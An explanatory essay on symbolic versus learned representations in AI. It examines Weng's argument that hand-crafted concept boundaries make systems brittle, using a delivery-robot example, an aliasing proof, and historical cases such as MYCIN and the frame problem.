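# Symbolic and emergent representations in AI: the brittleness argument and whether hand-crafted concept boundaries can be avoided

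## What makes a representation symbolic or emergent

In artificial intelligence, a representation is the set of internal states by which a system tells situations apart and on which its behaviour depends. Engineers can write a representation by hand, choosing the system's categories and what falls under each, or they can build a system that learns, whose internal states form from the signals it receives and the actions it takes. Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, calls a hand-written representation symbolic and a learned one emergent.

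The distinction matters because of an old complaint that AI programs are brittle, meaning that they fail, often abruptly, when conditions differ from those their designers expected. Weng and colleagues blame hand-written concepts. No designer models every aspect of the world that matters, and a system built from the designer's concepts cannot represent what the designer left out. They argue that learned representations avoid this problem because no person drew their boundaries. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "symbolic" and "emergent" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

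### One robot, built twice

A small delivery robot, for example, drives along pavements and must tell passable ground from obstacles. It has a camera, a laser range finder and two motorised wheels.

A programmer can build a representation by hand, by writing a list of categories, say `flat`, `kerb`, `person` and `pole`, and a rule for applying each. For example, a step higher than four centimetres is a `kerb`. That four-centimetre threshold is a concept boundary, which separates the situations that fall under a concept from those that don't. Another rule turns `flat` into the signal `clear` and every other category into `obstacle`.

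The part that decides what to do next can be a finite automaton, the simplest formal model of a machine with a memory. An automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a lookup table δ: Q × Σ → Q that gives the next state for every pairing of state and input. The robot's table could look like this:

| Current state | Next state after `clear` | Next state after `obstacle` |
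|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving | Waiting |
| Waiting | Checking | Waiting |
| Checking | Driving | Waiting |

The wheels turn only in the driving state, so after an obstacle the robot needs two clear readings in a row before it moves. If it starts out driving, these three states sort every history of readings into three groups: histories that end in an obstacle, histories that end in an obstacle and then a single clear reading, and all the rest. Differences between histories in the same group no longer affect what the robot does. Weng (2011), in *Why Have We Passed “Neural Networks Do Not Abstract Well”?*, treats this grouping as the great strength of automata. Weng's example automaton reads words and reaches the same state after "young cat" as after "kitten", so a single rule for what comes next covers both. But Weng adds that the credit for the abstraction belongs to the human designer.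 The meaning of `obstacle` is recorded only in the design document.

The other way is to train a neural network. The camera image enters as a long list of numbers, one or more per pixel. Layers of simple units process it. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the answer on. The last unit gives a number between 0 and 1, high for passable ground. The weights start out random, so the early answers are useless. For each training image, a program compares the output with the right answer, works out how the error E would change if each weight w were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

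w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Backpropagation is the standard method for computing, layer by layer, the derivatives needed to train a neural network. The correct answers used in training may come from people who label pictures, or from a robot's record of whether its wheels stalled on a patch of ground.

In the trained network, pavement produces one pattern of activation across the middle units, perhaps (0.8, 0.0, 0.3, …) with hundreds of entries, and a kerb produces a different one. Nobody decided what the third number stands for, and it may not correspond to anything people have a word for. The patterns still serve the same purpose as `flat` and `kerb` in the hand-written program, because they differ when the robot has to act differently.

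Some researchers would hesitate to call such a pattern a representation. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?* reports that scientists' usage varies considerably, and that the most permissive usage requires only correlation. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) requires the internal state to carry information about relevant features of the environment beyond what the sensors are delivering. The automaton's waiting state meets this requirement, since it records an obstacle that may have left the camera's view. It can also be wrong, if the pedestrian has already walked off. The network's pattern does not meet the requirement, because it is computed afresh from each image. The permissive sense is enough for the brittleness argument, because a robot, with or without a memory, goes wrong whenever two situations that need different actions leave it in the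 same internal state.

### Weng's two definitions

Cognitive scientists had already drawn a similar divide between symbolic and subsymbolic approaches. *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* (Eliasmith and Bechtel, 2003) describes the two as competing since the 1950s and differing over both what computation is and what representations are. Many people call the non-symbolic side "connectionist". Weng finds that word misleading because many symbolic models are also networks, and proposed "emergent" instead.

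*Symbolic Models and Emergent Models* (Weng, 2012), a review of agent models, proposes that an emergent representation arises autonomously from a system's interactions with the outside world and with its own interior, through its sensors (which receive signals) and effectors (which act). Such a representation uses no handcrafted content or boundaries for concepts about the world outside the body. Weng's 2011 article uses the same wording. *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines* (Weng, Zheng and Wu, 2022) gives the shortest definition of a symbolic representation, which is an internal representation made up of concept areas, where a human has crafted the content of each area and the boundaries between them.

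The definition of "emergent" rules out handcrafted concepts about the environment but leaves the engineer free to choose the sensors, the number of units and the learning rule. Weng's own design, the developmental network, runs on a hand-written learning program. However, Weng counts a partly handcrafted hybrid as symbolic, even if it has only one handcrafted concept boundary, so "symbolic" includes many systems that their builders consider learned.

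It isn't clear whether the robot's pavement network is symbolic or emergent. It is a feedforward network with gradient-based learning, which the 2011 article lists among the emergent models. But it also has a handcrafted loss function, the formula that scores errors during training, and the 2022 text counts such a formula as a "symbolic function" that ties an agent to one task.

Weng's review also offers two ways of relating the kinds. The first applies the definitions above, classifying the representation inside a system by who set its content. The second classifies by standpoint, so that a symbolic representation is what outside observers write down about a brain's behaviour, and an emergent representation is what the brain has inside it. For example, someone watching the trained robot could draw up a table of when it stops and when it drives on. The table would be symbolic, and it might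 be accurate even if nothing in the network looked like a table. Under this approach, the robot has a symbolic representation for each observer as well as the emergent one inside it, rather than only one kind, as under the first.

Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007), in *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, had already described the designer of a symbolic system as a third-party observer, whose categories record how the designer sees the relation between the system and its surroundings. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, applies the idea to people. In his account, symbols and rules are approximate descriptions of lower-level processes. They are useful but don't capture well how graded and context-sensitive human thought is. The standpoint view is probably more natural for minds, but the category view matters more for the brittleness argument, because a description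 can't make a robot fail if only an observer uses it.

Neither view has much to do with the "emergent abilities" of large language models, which are abilities that small models lack and larger ones show. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews the best-known cases, including a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Some of these jumps become gradual improvements under a more continuous measure of success, though researchers dispute how general that finding is. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where good performance comes with new, compressed representations inside the network, which is closer to Weng's concern with internal states. But Weng asks only where a representation came from, and the model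 that scored 1% learned its internal states just as the largest one did.

### The symbol grounding problem

Two decades before Weng's review, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol could mean anything to the machine that uses it. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) defines a symbol system by eight conditions, all of which are required. The system manipulates (1) physical tokens of arbitrary shape using (2) explicit rules that are (3) themselves made of tokens. The manipulation depends (4) only on the tokens' shape and consists of (5) combining and recombining them. The system has (6) atomic tokens and (7) composite strings of them, and (8) a person can interpret the whole system systematically. A thermostat that turns on the furnace below 70 degrees acts as if it followed a rule, but it is not a symbol system because the rule is not explicitly represented inside it.

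The rules respond only to the shapes of the symbols, so their meanings don't affect what the program does. Renaming `person` to `x17` throughout the robot's program would not change how the robot drives. Harnad compares the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads to more signs, not to the things they stand for. The signs have meaning only to us, and the grounding problem is how to make their interpretation intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

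The usual reply is to connect the symbols to cameras and motors. Harnad thinks this skips the hard part, picking out what each symbol refers to, and proposes building up from the senses instead. Iconic representations are analogue copies of sensory input, good enough for judging how similar two views are. Categorical representations filter those copies down to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything easily confused with them. A few of these filters may be innate, but most must be learned from experience, and Harnad names neural networks as a natural candidate for learning them. A name attached to such a filter is a grounded elementary symbol, and combining names can produce further symbols. A robot with grounded symbols for "step" and "road" could learn "kerb" as a step that borders a road.

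Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, give a reason to think that symbols defined only by other symbols, as in a dictionary, can have meaning. A computer can store a fraction as a pair of integers (a, b), where a is the numerator only because of how the rules for adding and multiplying pairs use it. This kind of meaning comes from a symbol's role among other symbols, and they argue that language models plausibly have it without any grounding.

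Harnad's problem also differs from brittleness. A pocket calculator has no grounded symbols, yet it gets its sums right. Both problems arise when the world changes after the designer has finished the design. *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes* (Weng, 2018) describes such a case. A driver who meets unfamiliar road signs abroad can pull over and start learning them, while a symbolic machine is limited to the meanings in its programmer's document.

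### Three contrasts that come apart

"Symbolic or emergent" runs together three questions. Do the internal states come in separate units, or do they vary continuously? Did a person design them, or did the system learn them? And does their connection to the world hold by itself, or does it need a human interpreter? A set of hand-written rules into which a clerk types `kerb` is discrete, designed and dependent on an interpreter. The pavement network is continuous, learned and grounded in its camera. Every other combination exists too:

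| States | Origin | Link to the world | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Designed | Grounded | A bump switch that cuts the motors |
| Discrete | Learned | Grounded | Network units that learn from camera images and fire either 1 or 0 |
| Discrete | Learned | Needs an interpreter | Numbered word groups that a program finds in typed text |
| Continuous | Designed | Grounded | A fixed image filter, or a laser range reading |
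| Continuous | Designed | Needs an interpreter | Lists of numbers that an engineer assigns to symbols |
| Continuous | Learned | Needs an interpreter | Word vectors learned from text alone |

Some learned codes are discrete, although people often take discreteness for the mark of a symbol. In the simplest version of Weng's developmental network, only the internal unit whose weights best match the current input fires, with value 1, while the others stay at 0. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network, which McClelland describes, stores memories as patterns of 1 and −1 by adjusting its weights, and can usually recover a pattern from a distorted copy. The 2018 survey *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* treats categories as discrete because each has a boundary with its neighbours, even though those boundaries can move and be vague.

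Continuous features can also be designed by hand. A Gabor filter, for example, is a fixed mathematical template that responds most strongly to stripes of one width and orientation. Its output varies smoothly, but an engineer chose what it responds to. Weng and colleagues put laser range finding in the same class. A laser range finder measures one distance per scanned point, and it fails when there is a mirror at that point because no light comes back. Its reading is linked to the world as directly as any sensor's could be, yet it still leaves things out. Since neither continuity nor grounding protects a system from its designer's omissions, the brittleness argument has to rest on the contrast between designed and learned representations.

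Vector-symbolic architectures belong in the row for engineer-assigned numbers. They represent each symbol as a long list of numbers, and arithmetic on these lists builds trees, graphs and logical formulas. Harnad argued that networks are not symbol systems because their patterns do not combine according to a formal syntax, but Piantadosi and colleagues point out that the lists in vector-symbolic architectures do.

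The three contrasts also explain a disagreement about hidden Markov models. Such a model assumes that something moves between a few unseen states with certain probabilities, and that each state produces observable readings with its own probabilities. The robot might use one to infer `gravel` or `smooth paving` from the vibration of its wheels. Weng (2015), in *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines*, classifies these models as symbolic, along with belief networks and other graphical models, because "adding probability does not change the nature of symbolic representation". A person gives each state its meaning, and people choose the state's training data to match. The probabilities only improve the boundary between states. Vernon and colleagues take the same view of probabilistic methods in symbolic systems.

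Researchers who care about structure classify the models differently. AIhub's *Relational neurosymbolic Markov models* (2026) contrasts the unstructured hidden states of an ordinary Markov model with symbolic states, which are relations such as hit(robot, tnt) from which logic can derive destroyed(robot). The ordinary model wouldn't count as symbolic under Harnad's definition either, because its states don't combine.

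Weng gives a uniform answer for hidden Markov models, but under his own test the answer depends on how the model is trained. If an engineer sorts the recordings into gravel and paving and trains one state on each, the boundary is handcrafted. But engineers can also fit the model to unsorted recordings. They then choose the number of states, much as they choose the number of units in a network. The data determine what each state responds to, and the states may never be named.

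## The brittleness argument, premise by premise

The view that symbolic systems are brittle is close to a consensus. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), for instance, introduce a journal article by recalling that early rule-based systems "proved brittle and hard to scale in complex, noisy environments". Weng and colleagues go further and blame the designer's omissions, which they put down to hand-crafted designs not being optimal. Their explanation takes up a few sentences of a patent application for DN-2, the second version of the developmental network, and it skips some steps. With the gaps filled in, it runs as follows:

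1. A symbolic representation consists of concept areas, and a person has crafted the content of each area and the boundaries between them.
2. No designer can list everything that matters in an uncontrolled environment.
3. A system cannot respond to a difference that its representation does not make.
4. So a symbolic system fails when a difference that its designer left out matters for what it should do.
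5. Representations learned from rich sensors have no such gap.

A lane-keeping program illustrates the first four steps. *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (Weng, 2021) describes a programmer who models a road by its lane edges. The program finds edge pixels in a camera image. Each edge pixel then votes for every straight line that could pass through it (a method called the Hough transform), and the program treats the two lines with the most votes as the lane. When weather or wear hides the paint, the program fails because "edge" and "lane line" are its only concepts. Taken literally, the procedure also can't report that there is no lane, since some pair of lines always has the most votes.

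### What a shared code costs

Premise 3 has a short proof. Let φ(s) be the internal code that a system computes in situation s, and let π be the rule that maps this code to an action. Let r(s, a) be the regret of action a in situation s, defined as the loss from a minus the loss from the best action in s, so it is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one.

Suppose that situations s₁ and s₂ have the same code k, and that no single action is best in both. The system takes the action π(k) either way. If s₂ makes up a fraction p of the encounters with code k, and s₁ the rest, the average regret of an action a is

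R(a) = (1 − p) r(s₁, a) + p r(s₂, a)

Neither term can be negative, and at least one is positive if both situations sometimes occur, because a is not best in both. So R(a) is above zero for every action. Picking actions at random doesn't help, since the result is a weighted average of the R(a) values and can't be lower than the smallest. A cleverer rule doesn't help either, because its only input is k. Engineers call this aliasing.

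Suppose the delivery robot's code for "path clear" covers both open ground and sheet glass. Continuing carries a penalty of 100 at glass and none on open ground. Stopping carries a penalty of 1 on open ground, for the delay, and none at glass.

| Share of glass among "path clear" readings | Average cost of going on | Average cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 0.98 |

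A robot with separate codes for glass and open ground would have no loss in either row. With one code for both, the better action changes at p = 1/101, or just under 1%, where 100p = 1 − p.

Suppose that engineers tune the robot in a suburb where glass makes up 0.1% of the readings. Going on is the right rule there, and the missing distinction costs 0.1 per encounter, which they may never notice. Then the company moves the robot to a district full of bus shelters, where the share is 2%. The old rule now costs twenty times as much. Switching to "stop" brings the cost down from 2.0 to 0.98, so about half of the damage came from an outdated rule, and someone could repair that half without touching the representation. The other 0.98 is the price of the shared code. (A robot that stops at every clear path is also not delivering anything.)

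The proof has two limits. First, the code has to include everything the system could use at that moment, including memory. If the robot remembers that it passed a shelter's metal frame a second ago, the two situations no longer share a code. Second, the system may be able to gather the missing information. Suppose the robot has a third option, creeping forward until its bumper touches something, with a loss of 0.2 on open ground and 2 at glass. If the probability of glass is 2%, the average loss from creeping is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.236, much lower than from going on or stopping. The loss is still above zero, as the proof requires, but the touch gives the robot a reading that distinguishes glass from air. If the probability of glass is 0.1%, going on at normal speed still has the lowest average loss.

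So premise 3 is true at any given moment, but the "fails" in step 4 covers failures of very different severity. A missing distinction can do almost no harm for years if the case is rare or a cautious action has little downside.

### Can a designer list everything that matters?

Weng's 2011 article supports premise 2 by counting possible inputs. If an input involves c concepts and each has v possible values, there are vᶜ possible inputs. With 22 concepts and four values each, there are 4²², or about 17.6 trillion, which is more than there are neurons in the brain. No one can examine that many cases and decide which to treat alike, so designers write conditions for whole groups of cases without checking every member. Weng calls this a complexity reason for brittleness.

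The count is right, but it probably isn't the main problem, because the delivery robot's four-centimetre rule for a `kerb` covers any number of steps without anyone having to list them. The bigger danger is a concept missing from the list. Weng's own sample list has 23 concepts for describing an object, from shape and colour to edibility, price and owner. It doesn't include transparency, although material and surface reflectance are closely related.

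Weng and colleagues also point to 26 measures of "muddiness", in five categories, as reasons why narrow AI is brittle outside settings made by people. Weng (2008), in *Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*, sets out such a list:

| Category | What makes a task muddier |
|---|---|
| External environment | The programmer doesn't know it; it is complex, uncontrolled, changing or hard to foresee |
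| Input | It is raw, large and varied, with cluttered backgrounds and hidden parts; the agent must seek it out; the sense involved is complex, or there are several |
| Internal environment | It must be large; nobody supplies the representation; a teacher can neither observe nor set its states; the relevant past is long and patchy |
| Output | It drives effectors with no human processing; it is large; the type of action is complex, or there are several |
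| Goal | It is hard to define mathematically from the input; it changes; nobody gives it in advance; people convey it in a complex way, such as speech |

Weng scores each factor and multiplies the scores to get the muddiness of the task. A factor with raw quantity xᵢ scores mᵢ = aᵢ log₂(xᵢ + 1) + 1, where the weight aᵢ lies between 0 and 1. For input size, a single letter or digit has 36 possible values, while an image of 240 by 320 pixels with one byte per pixel has 256⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰. With a weight of 0.1, the character scores about 1.5 and the image about 61,000. Weng warns against reading much into such figures and wants the scheme to guide intuition. On that basis, word processing and computer chess are clean tasks, visual recognition, speech recognition and translation are muddy, and discovering new scientific facts is very muddy.

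The table is a useful checklist of things that designers get wrong, but it is partly circular as an explanation of brittleness, because one of the 26 factors is whether anyone can supply the internal representation in advance. If a task counts as muddy partly because nobody can hand-craft a representation for it, its muddiness can't fully explain why hand-crafting fails. Weng also expected machines without autonomous development to do poorly on the muddy tasks, but networks trained on large fixed datasets have since become good at speech recognition and translation. Muddiness therefore seems to indicate the limits of hand-written representations better than it indicates the limits of machines.

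People who build robots offer better support for premise 2. In March 2026, two pavement delivery robots in Chicago broke bus shelter glass two days apart. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* describes the first, a Serve Robotics machine that went through a panel. The second belonged to Coco Robotics, which described the crash as its first in more than 1 million miles of deliveries, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Two city agencies confirmed that the robots had hit the glass, according to Government Technology. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, the roboticist Vijay Kumar says that "there are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong", and that developers find them hard to predict because the environment is so unstructured.

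The crashes alone don't prove that either robot confused glass with open air, since a braking fault could also break a panel. They also don't show whether a hand-written category or a learned one was to blame. But if Coco's figure is right, they show that an important case may turn up only once in a million miles, and a designer could easily miss something that rare.

The standard way for designers to handle this is to add a category for everything else. The robot's program could end with the rule "if the reading fits no category, stop". That rule handles many things its author never thought of, such as a fallen tree or a sofa on the pavement, though it also causes some needless stops. It doesn't help with glass if glass gives the same reading as open ground, because that reading fits `flat`. So premise 2 needs a small correction, since the dangerous omissions are the ones that look like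 something already on the list.

Weng and colleagues explain omissions by saying that hand-crafted designs aren't optimal. This reason is weaker than premise 2, because an optimal design can leave things out on purpose. If glass makes up 0.1% of the readings and a glass detector costs more than 0.1 per encounter to run, the best design has no detector.

### The exemption for chess

Weng and colleagues restrict their claim to "natural" settings, meaning any setting that people haven't made entirely themselves. This exempts chess, Go and programming languages, which is reasonable because premise 2 is false in these settings. In chess, for example, whether a move is legal depends only on the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, all of which a person can write down.

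Weng (2020), in *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes*, similarly points out that people shielded IBM's chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo from the physical game by turning the board into symbols. A robot that had to find the pieces on a café table, in poor light and next to a cup of coffee, would be back in a natural setting, even though the game would be the same.

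The exemption is brief but important, because it means that a hand-crafted representation is brittle only relative to an environment, and people can change the environment as well as the representation. Instead of giving its robots a new concept, a city could put a strip of opaque tape across every shelter panel at the height of their lasers. Factories and warehouses routinely make changes like this. Weng's factor of "controlledness" is also a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between chess and a busy street.

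### The mirror and the policeman

Weng and colleagues' main example is lidar, a laser range finder that fails at mirrors. They prefer cameras, whose pixels carry far more information. For example, the apparent size of a car or pedestrian gives a clue to its distance, even beyond the laser's range.

But the failure at a mirror isn't caused by a concept boundary. Nobody wrote a rule that classifies mirrors as "open ground". The beam strikes the mirror at an angle and bounces away, so either no light comes back or it comes back from some other object and gives a false distance. When no light comes back, the laser gives the same blank reading for a mirror as for empty air, before any concept, hand-crafted or learned, is applied. By the proof above, a neural network trained on the same laser couldn't respond differently to the two.

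Comparing a hand-designed lidar system with a learned camera system also changes both the sensor and the origin of the representation. The lane-keeping program separates the two because it is hand-designed but uses a camera. Its pixels may well contain the snowbanks and tyre tracks that a driver would use, yet it still fails because its designer kept only straight lines. This makes it a much better example of what Weng and colleagues have in mind than their own mirror example.

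One could reply, with some justification, that choosing a range finder is itself hand-crafting, because the engineer has decided that distance matters. Weng's 2008 article notes that a laser scanner makes a ranging task less muddy than a pair of cameras does, which is one reason an engineer might choose it. But engineers also choose cameras and their resolution, frame rate and range of colours. In the algorithm in Weng's 2015 article, a person designs the size and format of the network's sensory and internal areas to suit the sensors and effectors. Weng and colleagues also list lidar among the inputs that DN-2 can use for navigation. If a lidar reading were a hand-crafted representation, DN-2 with a lidar would count as symbolic under Weng's rule that one hand-crafted boundary is enough.

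The policeman example is better, though it also mixes two problems. Weng and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that meets an officer standing in the middle of the lane and giving hand signals. They argue that no laser device can make out the signals from far enough away for the car to avoid running the officer over, which is again a sensor limit. Suppose the car instead has an excellent camera and a hand-written category `person`, with the rule "stop for a `person` in the lane". The car stops, but it stays stopped when the officer waves it through. This failure comes from the designer's boundary, which puts an officer with a raised palm and an officer beckoning in the same category even though they call for different actions.

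A learned representation would not solve this automatically. The camera records the raised palm, but the image doesn't contain the rule that people in this uniform may overrule a traffic light. The car would need some experience that connects the gesture with the right action.

### Learned representations merge situations too

The proof of premise 3 applies to every representation with fewer codes than there are situations to tell apart, regardless of who made the code. Every machine of finite size has a limited number of codes.

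Weng's developmental network is an unusually clear case. In its simplest version, only one of the n internal neurons fires at a time, so the internal area has exactly n possible responses. Even a small camera can produce 256⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰ different images, far more than there are neurons, so a huge number of images must share a response. This is mostly useful, because a network that gave every image its own response would have learned nothing it could use on the next one. Weng praised the finite automaton for similar merging, since it treats "kitten" and "young cat" alike from then on. Merging counts as abstraction if the situations need the same action and as aliasing if they don't.

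Networks trained by gradient descent have far more possible internal states, but their training does not specifically favor keeping every difference between inputs. If there is no glass in the training images, telling glass from air does not lower the training error, so the network will separate the two only by chance or as a by-product of some other distinction.

Weng and colleagues come close to conceding all this when they discuss missing information. They prove that if DN-2 loses part of its context, as when its GPS fails, it still predicts correctly provided the remaining context C′ fits only one full context C that it has learned, which they write as P(C | C′) = 1. If several full contexts fit, DN-2 chooses the one it has experienced most often. They admit that the prediction would fail at a crossroads where the network doesn't know when to turn and the GPS is down. This is the same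 problem the robot has with glass. Choosing the most frequent context also ignores how bad each error would be. Only 2% of the robot's "path clear" readings come from glass, so the rule would send the robot on, with an average loss of 2.0, compared with 0.98 for stopping.

### From "no hand-crafting" to "no gap"

Weng and colleagues write that emergent representations are free of handcrafted design and so "impossible to have a major missing aspect". This doesn't follow from the first four steps, which show only that a designer's omission can cause a gap. Without a designer, a gap can still arise because the sensor doesn't pick up a distinction, the network merges the cases it separates, or the distinction never mattered during training.

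The optimality theorem for DN-2 doesn't rule out brittleness either. It states that DN-2 is the maximum-likelihood estimate given its sensory and motor experience so far, its resources and the settings its designer chose. This means that, within those limits, its internal values are the ones that make the observed data most probable. A network can be optimal in this sense and still drive into a glass panel if nothing in its experience bears on glass.

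Weng's 2021 article makes a more careful version of the claim, which is about repair, and defines brittleness formally. A machine M uses a handcrafted set of symbols L, and the real world comes to require another set, L′, that partly overlaps with L. The machine then fails unless a programmer writes a mapping f from L′ to L that lets it work as before. In Weng's example, a machine built in Florida is deployed in Michigan, where it snows. The programmer has to decide which Florida symbol snow should map to, and will often get it wrong because the machine has so many hidden limitations. A developmental robot has no fixed symbols, so it can start learning about snow when it first sees it.

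If anything, the definition understates the problem for symbolic systems, because the argument about shared codes implies that a good mapping may not exist. If driving on snow calls for gentle braking, and no Florida symbol triggers gentle braking, then every choice of f is wrong and the programmer has to add a new symbol. The phrase "learns when it sees snow" also omits a step. A snowy scene can produce a new pattern inside the network at once, but the network learns to brake gently only from a teacher or from a skid. The first icy junction is therefore as dangerous for a robot that learns as for one that doesn't, though learning could help at the second.

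Weng also argues that many learned systems are brittle. A network trained to sort pictures into a fixed set of labels, as in competitions based on the image collection ImageNet, is brittle "for the same reason as the symbolic school". If Weng is right, a robust system must not only learn its internal states but also keep learning new outputs after its designers have finished. This is a much stronger requirement than premise 5, which requires only learning and rich sensors.

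The argument holds in a narrower form. A system goes wrong wherever its whole internal state merges situations that need different actions, and the harm depends on how often those situations occur and how bad the wrong action is. In an uncontrolled environment, a hand-crafted representation will almost certainly merge some of them, because its designer couldn't foresee them all, and the flaw remains until a person notices it and rewrites the program. A learned representation will also merge some, and it has the advantage only if the system's sensors detect the difference, its experience includes cases where the difference mattered, and it has enough capacity to store what it learned. So hand-crafted systems should do well inside the setting their designers had in mind and fail near its edges, often in ways the designers discover only afterwards.

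## What happened to systems built on hand-crafted concepts

Symbolic AI has a long enough record to test the brittleness argument. From the 1970s onwards, engineers built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI who had argued since 1958 that computers should reason about everyday facts, was one of their sharpest critics. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) calls these programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations.

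### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's main example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial blood infections and meningitis. Each of its rules has a pattern and an action. One well-known rule concludes, with certainty 0.7, that an organism is a streptococcus if it stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains. To identify an organism, MYCIN finds the rules that could name one and checks their conditions. If it can't yet tell whether a condition holds, it tries other rules that could settle the matter or asks the doctor. When all of a rule's conditions hold, MYCIN adds the conclusion to its database, where other rules can use it. If a second rule supports streptococcus with certainty 0.4, MYCIN combines the two certainties into 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. It then uses other rules to choose antibiotics for the likely organisms.

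McCarthy reports that the program, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases who had to work in the same way.

If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera makes patients lose fluid so fast that this one would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

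MYCIN's designers left out what happens to the patient while the drug is working. Its variables can stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness or death. Patients are also missing, in that the program can't compare one with another. In a later part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy adds that MYCIN makes no prognosis, so a doctor can't ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin. It therefore gives the same kind of answer whether or not the infection can wait for the antibiotic.

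MYCIN was much safer with a bacterium that wasn't on its list than with cholera, because it had an entry for cholera but returned "unrecognized response" for any new bacterium. *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, was new in this sense, since scientists came to understand it only after MYCIN's designers had finished their work.

Cholera was outside MYCIN's speciality, and any doctor would know to replace the patient's fluids. McCarthy accepts this and thinks it is unclear whether MYCIN needs common sense of its own when the physician supplies it.

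### The frame and qualification problems

To avoid the cholera mistake, a program has to predict what a treatment will do over time. Researchers who tried to write such predictions in logic ran into two difficulties that did not arise in MYCIN, because it made no predictions.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the first, the frame problem, in 1969. They wanted to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They had to state this explicitly because, in logic, a statement of what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. With m actions and n changeable facts, a designer might have to write m × n statements about what stays the same, or 20,000 for 40 actions and 500 facts.

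The second difficulty is the qualification problem, which concerns the conditions an action needs to work. McCarthy's 1980 example is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars have to be present, unbroken and the right fit for the rowlocks, and the boat mustn't leak. However long the list gets, a reader can always think of another condition, so a program that had to check all of them would never start the crossing.

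Both problems seem to support the view that nobody can list everything that matters. But symbolic researchers responded by letting a program draw conclusions it may later withdraw. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never cancel a conclusion. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of McCarthy's lecture, points out that people don't reason this way. If you know a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a lift. You change your mind when you hear that the car is being repaired, and change it back when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

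McCarthy's own method, circumscription, assumes that a property holds of as few things as the stated facts allow. A designer can write:

bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

penguin(x) → abnormal(x)

The program treats a bird as abnormal only if the facts it has been given imply that it is. Handling ostriches takes one more line, and the first two stay as they are. Likewise, the program can assume the boat is usable unless the facts imply otherwise.

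Assuming that as few things change as possible was not enough to solve the frame problem. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man called Fred. A program that makes this assumption can conclude that the gun stayed loaded and Fred died. It can equally conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred lived, because both versions contain only one change after the gun is loaded. Raymond Reiter published a solution for simple actions in 1991. For each changeable fact, the designer writes one statement listing every action that can make it true or false, and the program assumes that nothing else affects it. The number of statements then grows with the number of changeable facts, rather than with that number multiplied by the number of actions.

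Reiter's solution works only if the designer's list of causes is complete. Defaults have a similar limit. Until someone adds the exception, a program with the two lines above will conclude that a bird with a broken wing can fly. These methods make omissions much easier to repair, but they don't help the program detect them.

McCarthy later called this ease of repair "elaboration tolerance", meaning how readily people can change a set of statements to allow for new circumstances. He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. A program can represent each position by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, and solve the puzzle quickly. If someone then adds that only one of the missionaries can row, the three numbers are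 no longer enough, because they don't record which missionary is where. The designer has to start again, whereas a person can simply take in the extra sentence. In the 1984 lecture McCarthy had already complained that the usual ways of changing programs "amount to education by brain surgery".

Another remedy was to add probabilities to symbolic systems, but these also have trouble with missing concepts. Suppose a medical program lists only two kinds of pneumonia, A and B, and treats them as equally common. A patient with an unlisted disease has findings that A would produce in one case in 1,000 and B in one case in 10,000. The program gives A a probability of 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001), or about 91%, although neither disease fits well. The designer could reserve 1% of the starting probability for "something else" and guess that such cases would produce these findings 20% of the time. "Something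 else" would then get about 79%, which is a useful warning, but that figure depends on the designer's guess about diseases that nobody has described.

### Holland's learned rules

In a 1986 chapter called "Escaping Brittleness", John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, agreed that expert systems were brittle and proposed learning as the solution. In a book published the same year, Holland and his co-authors wrote about learning "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems", a passage Bull and Kovacs quote at the start of *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*.

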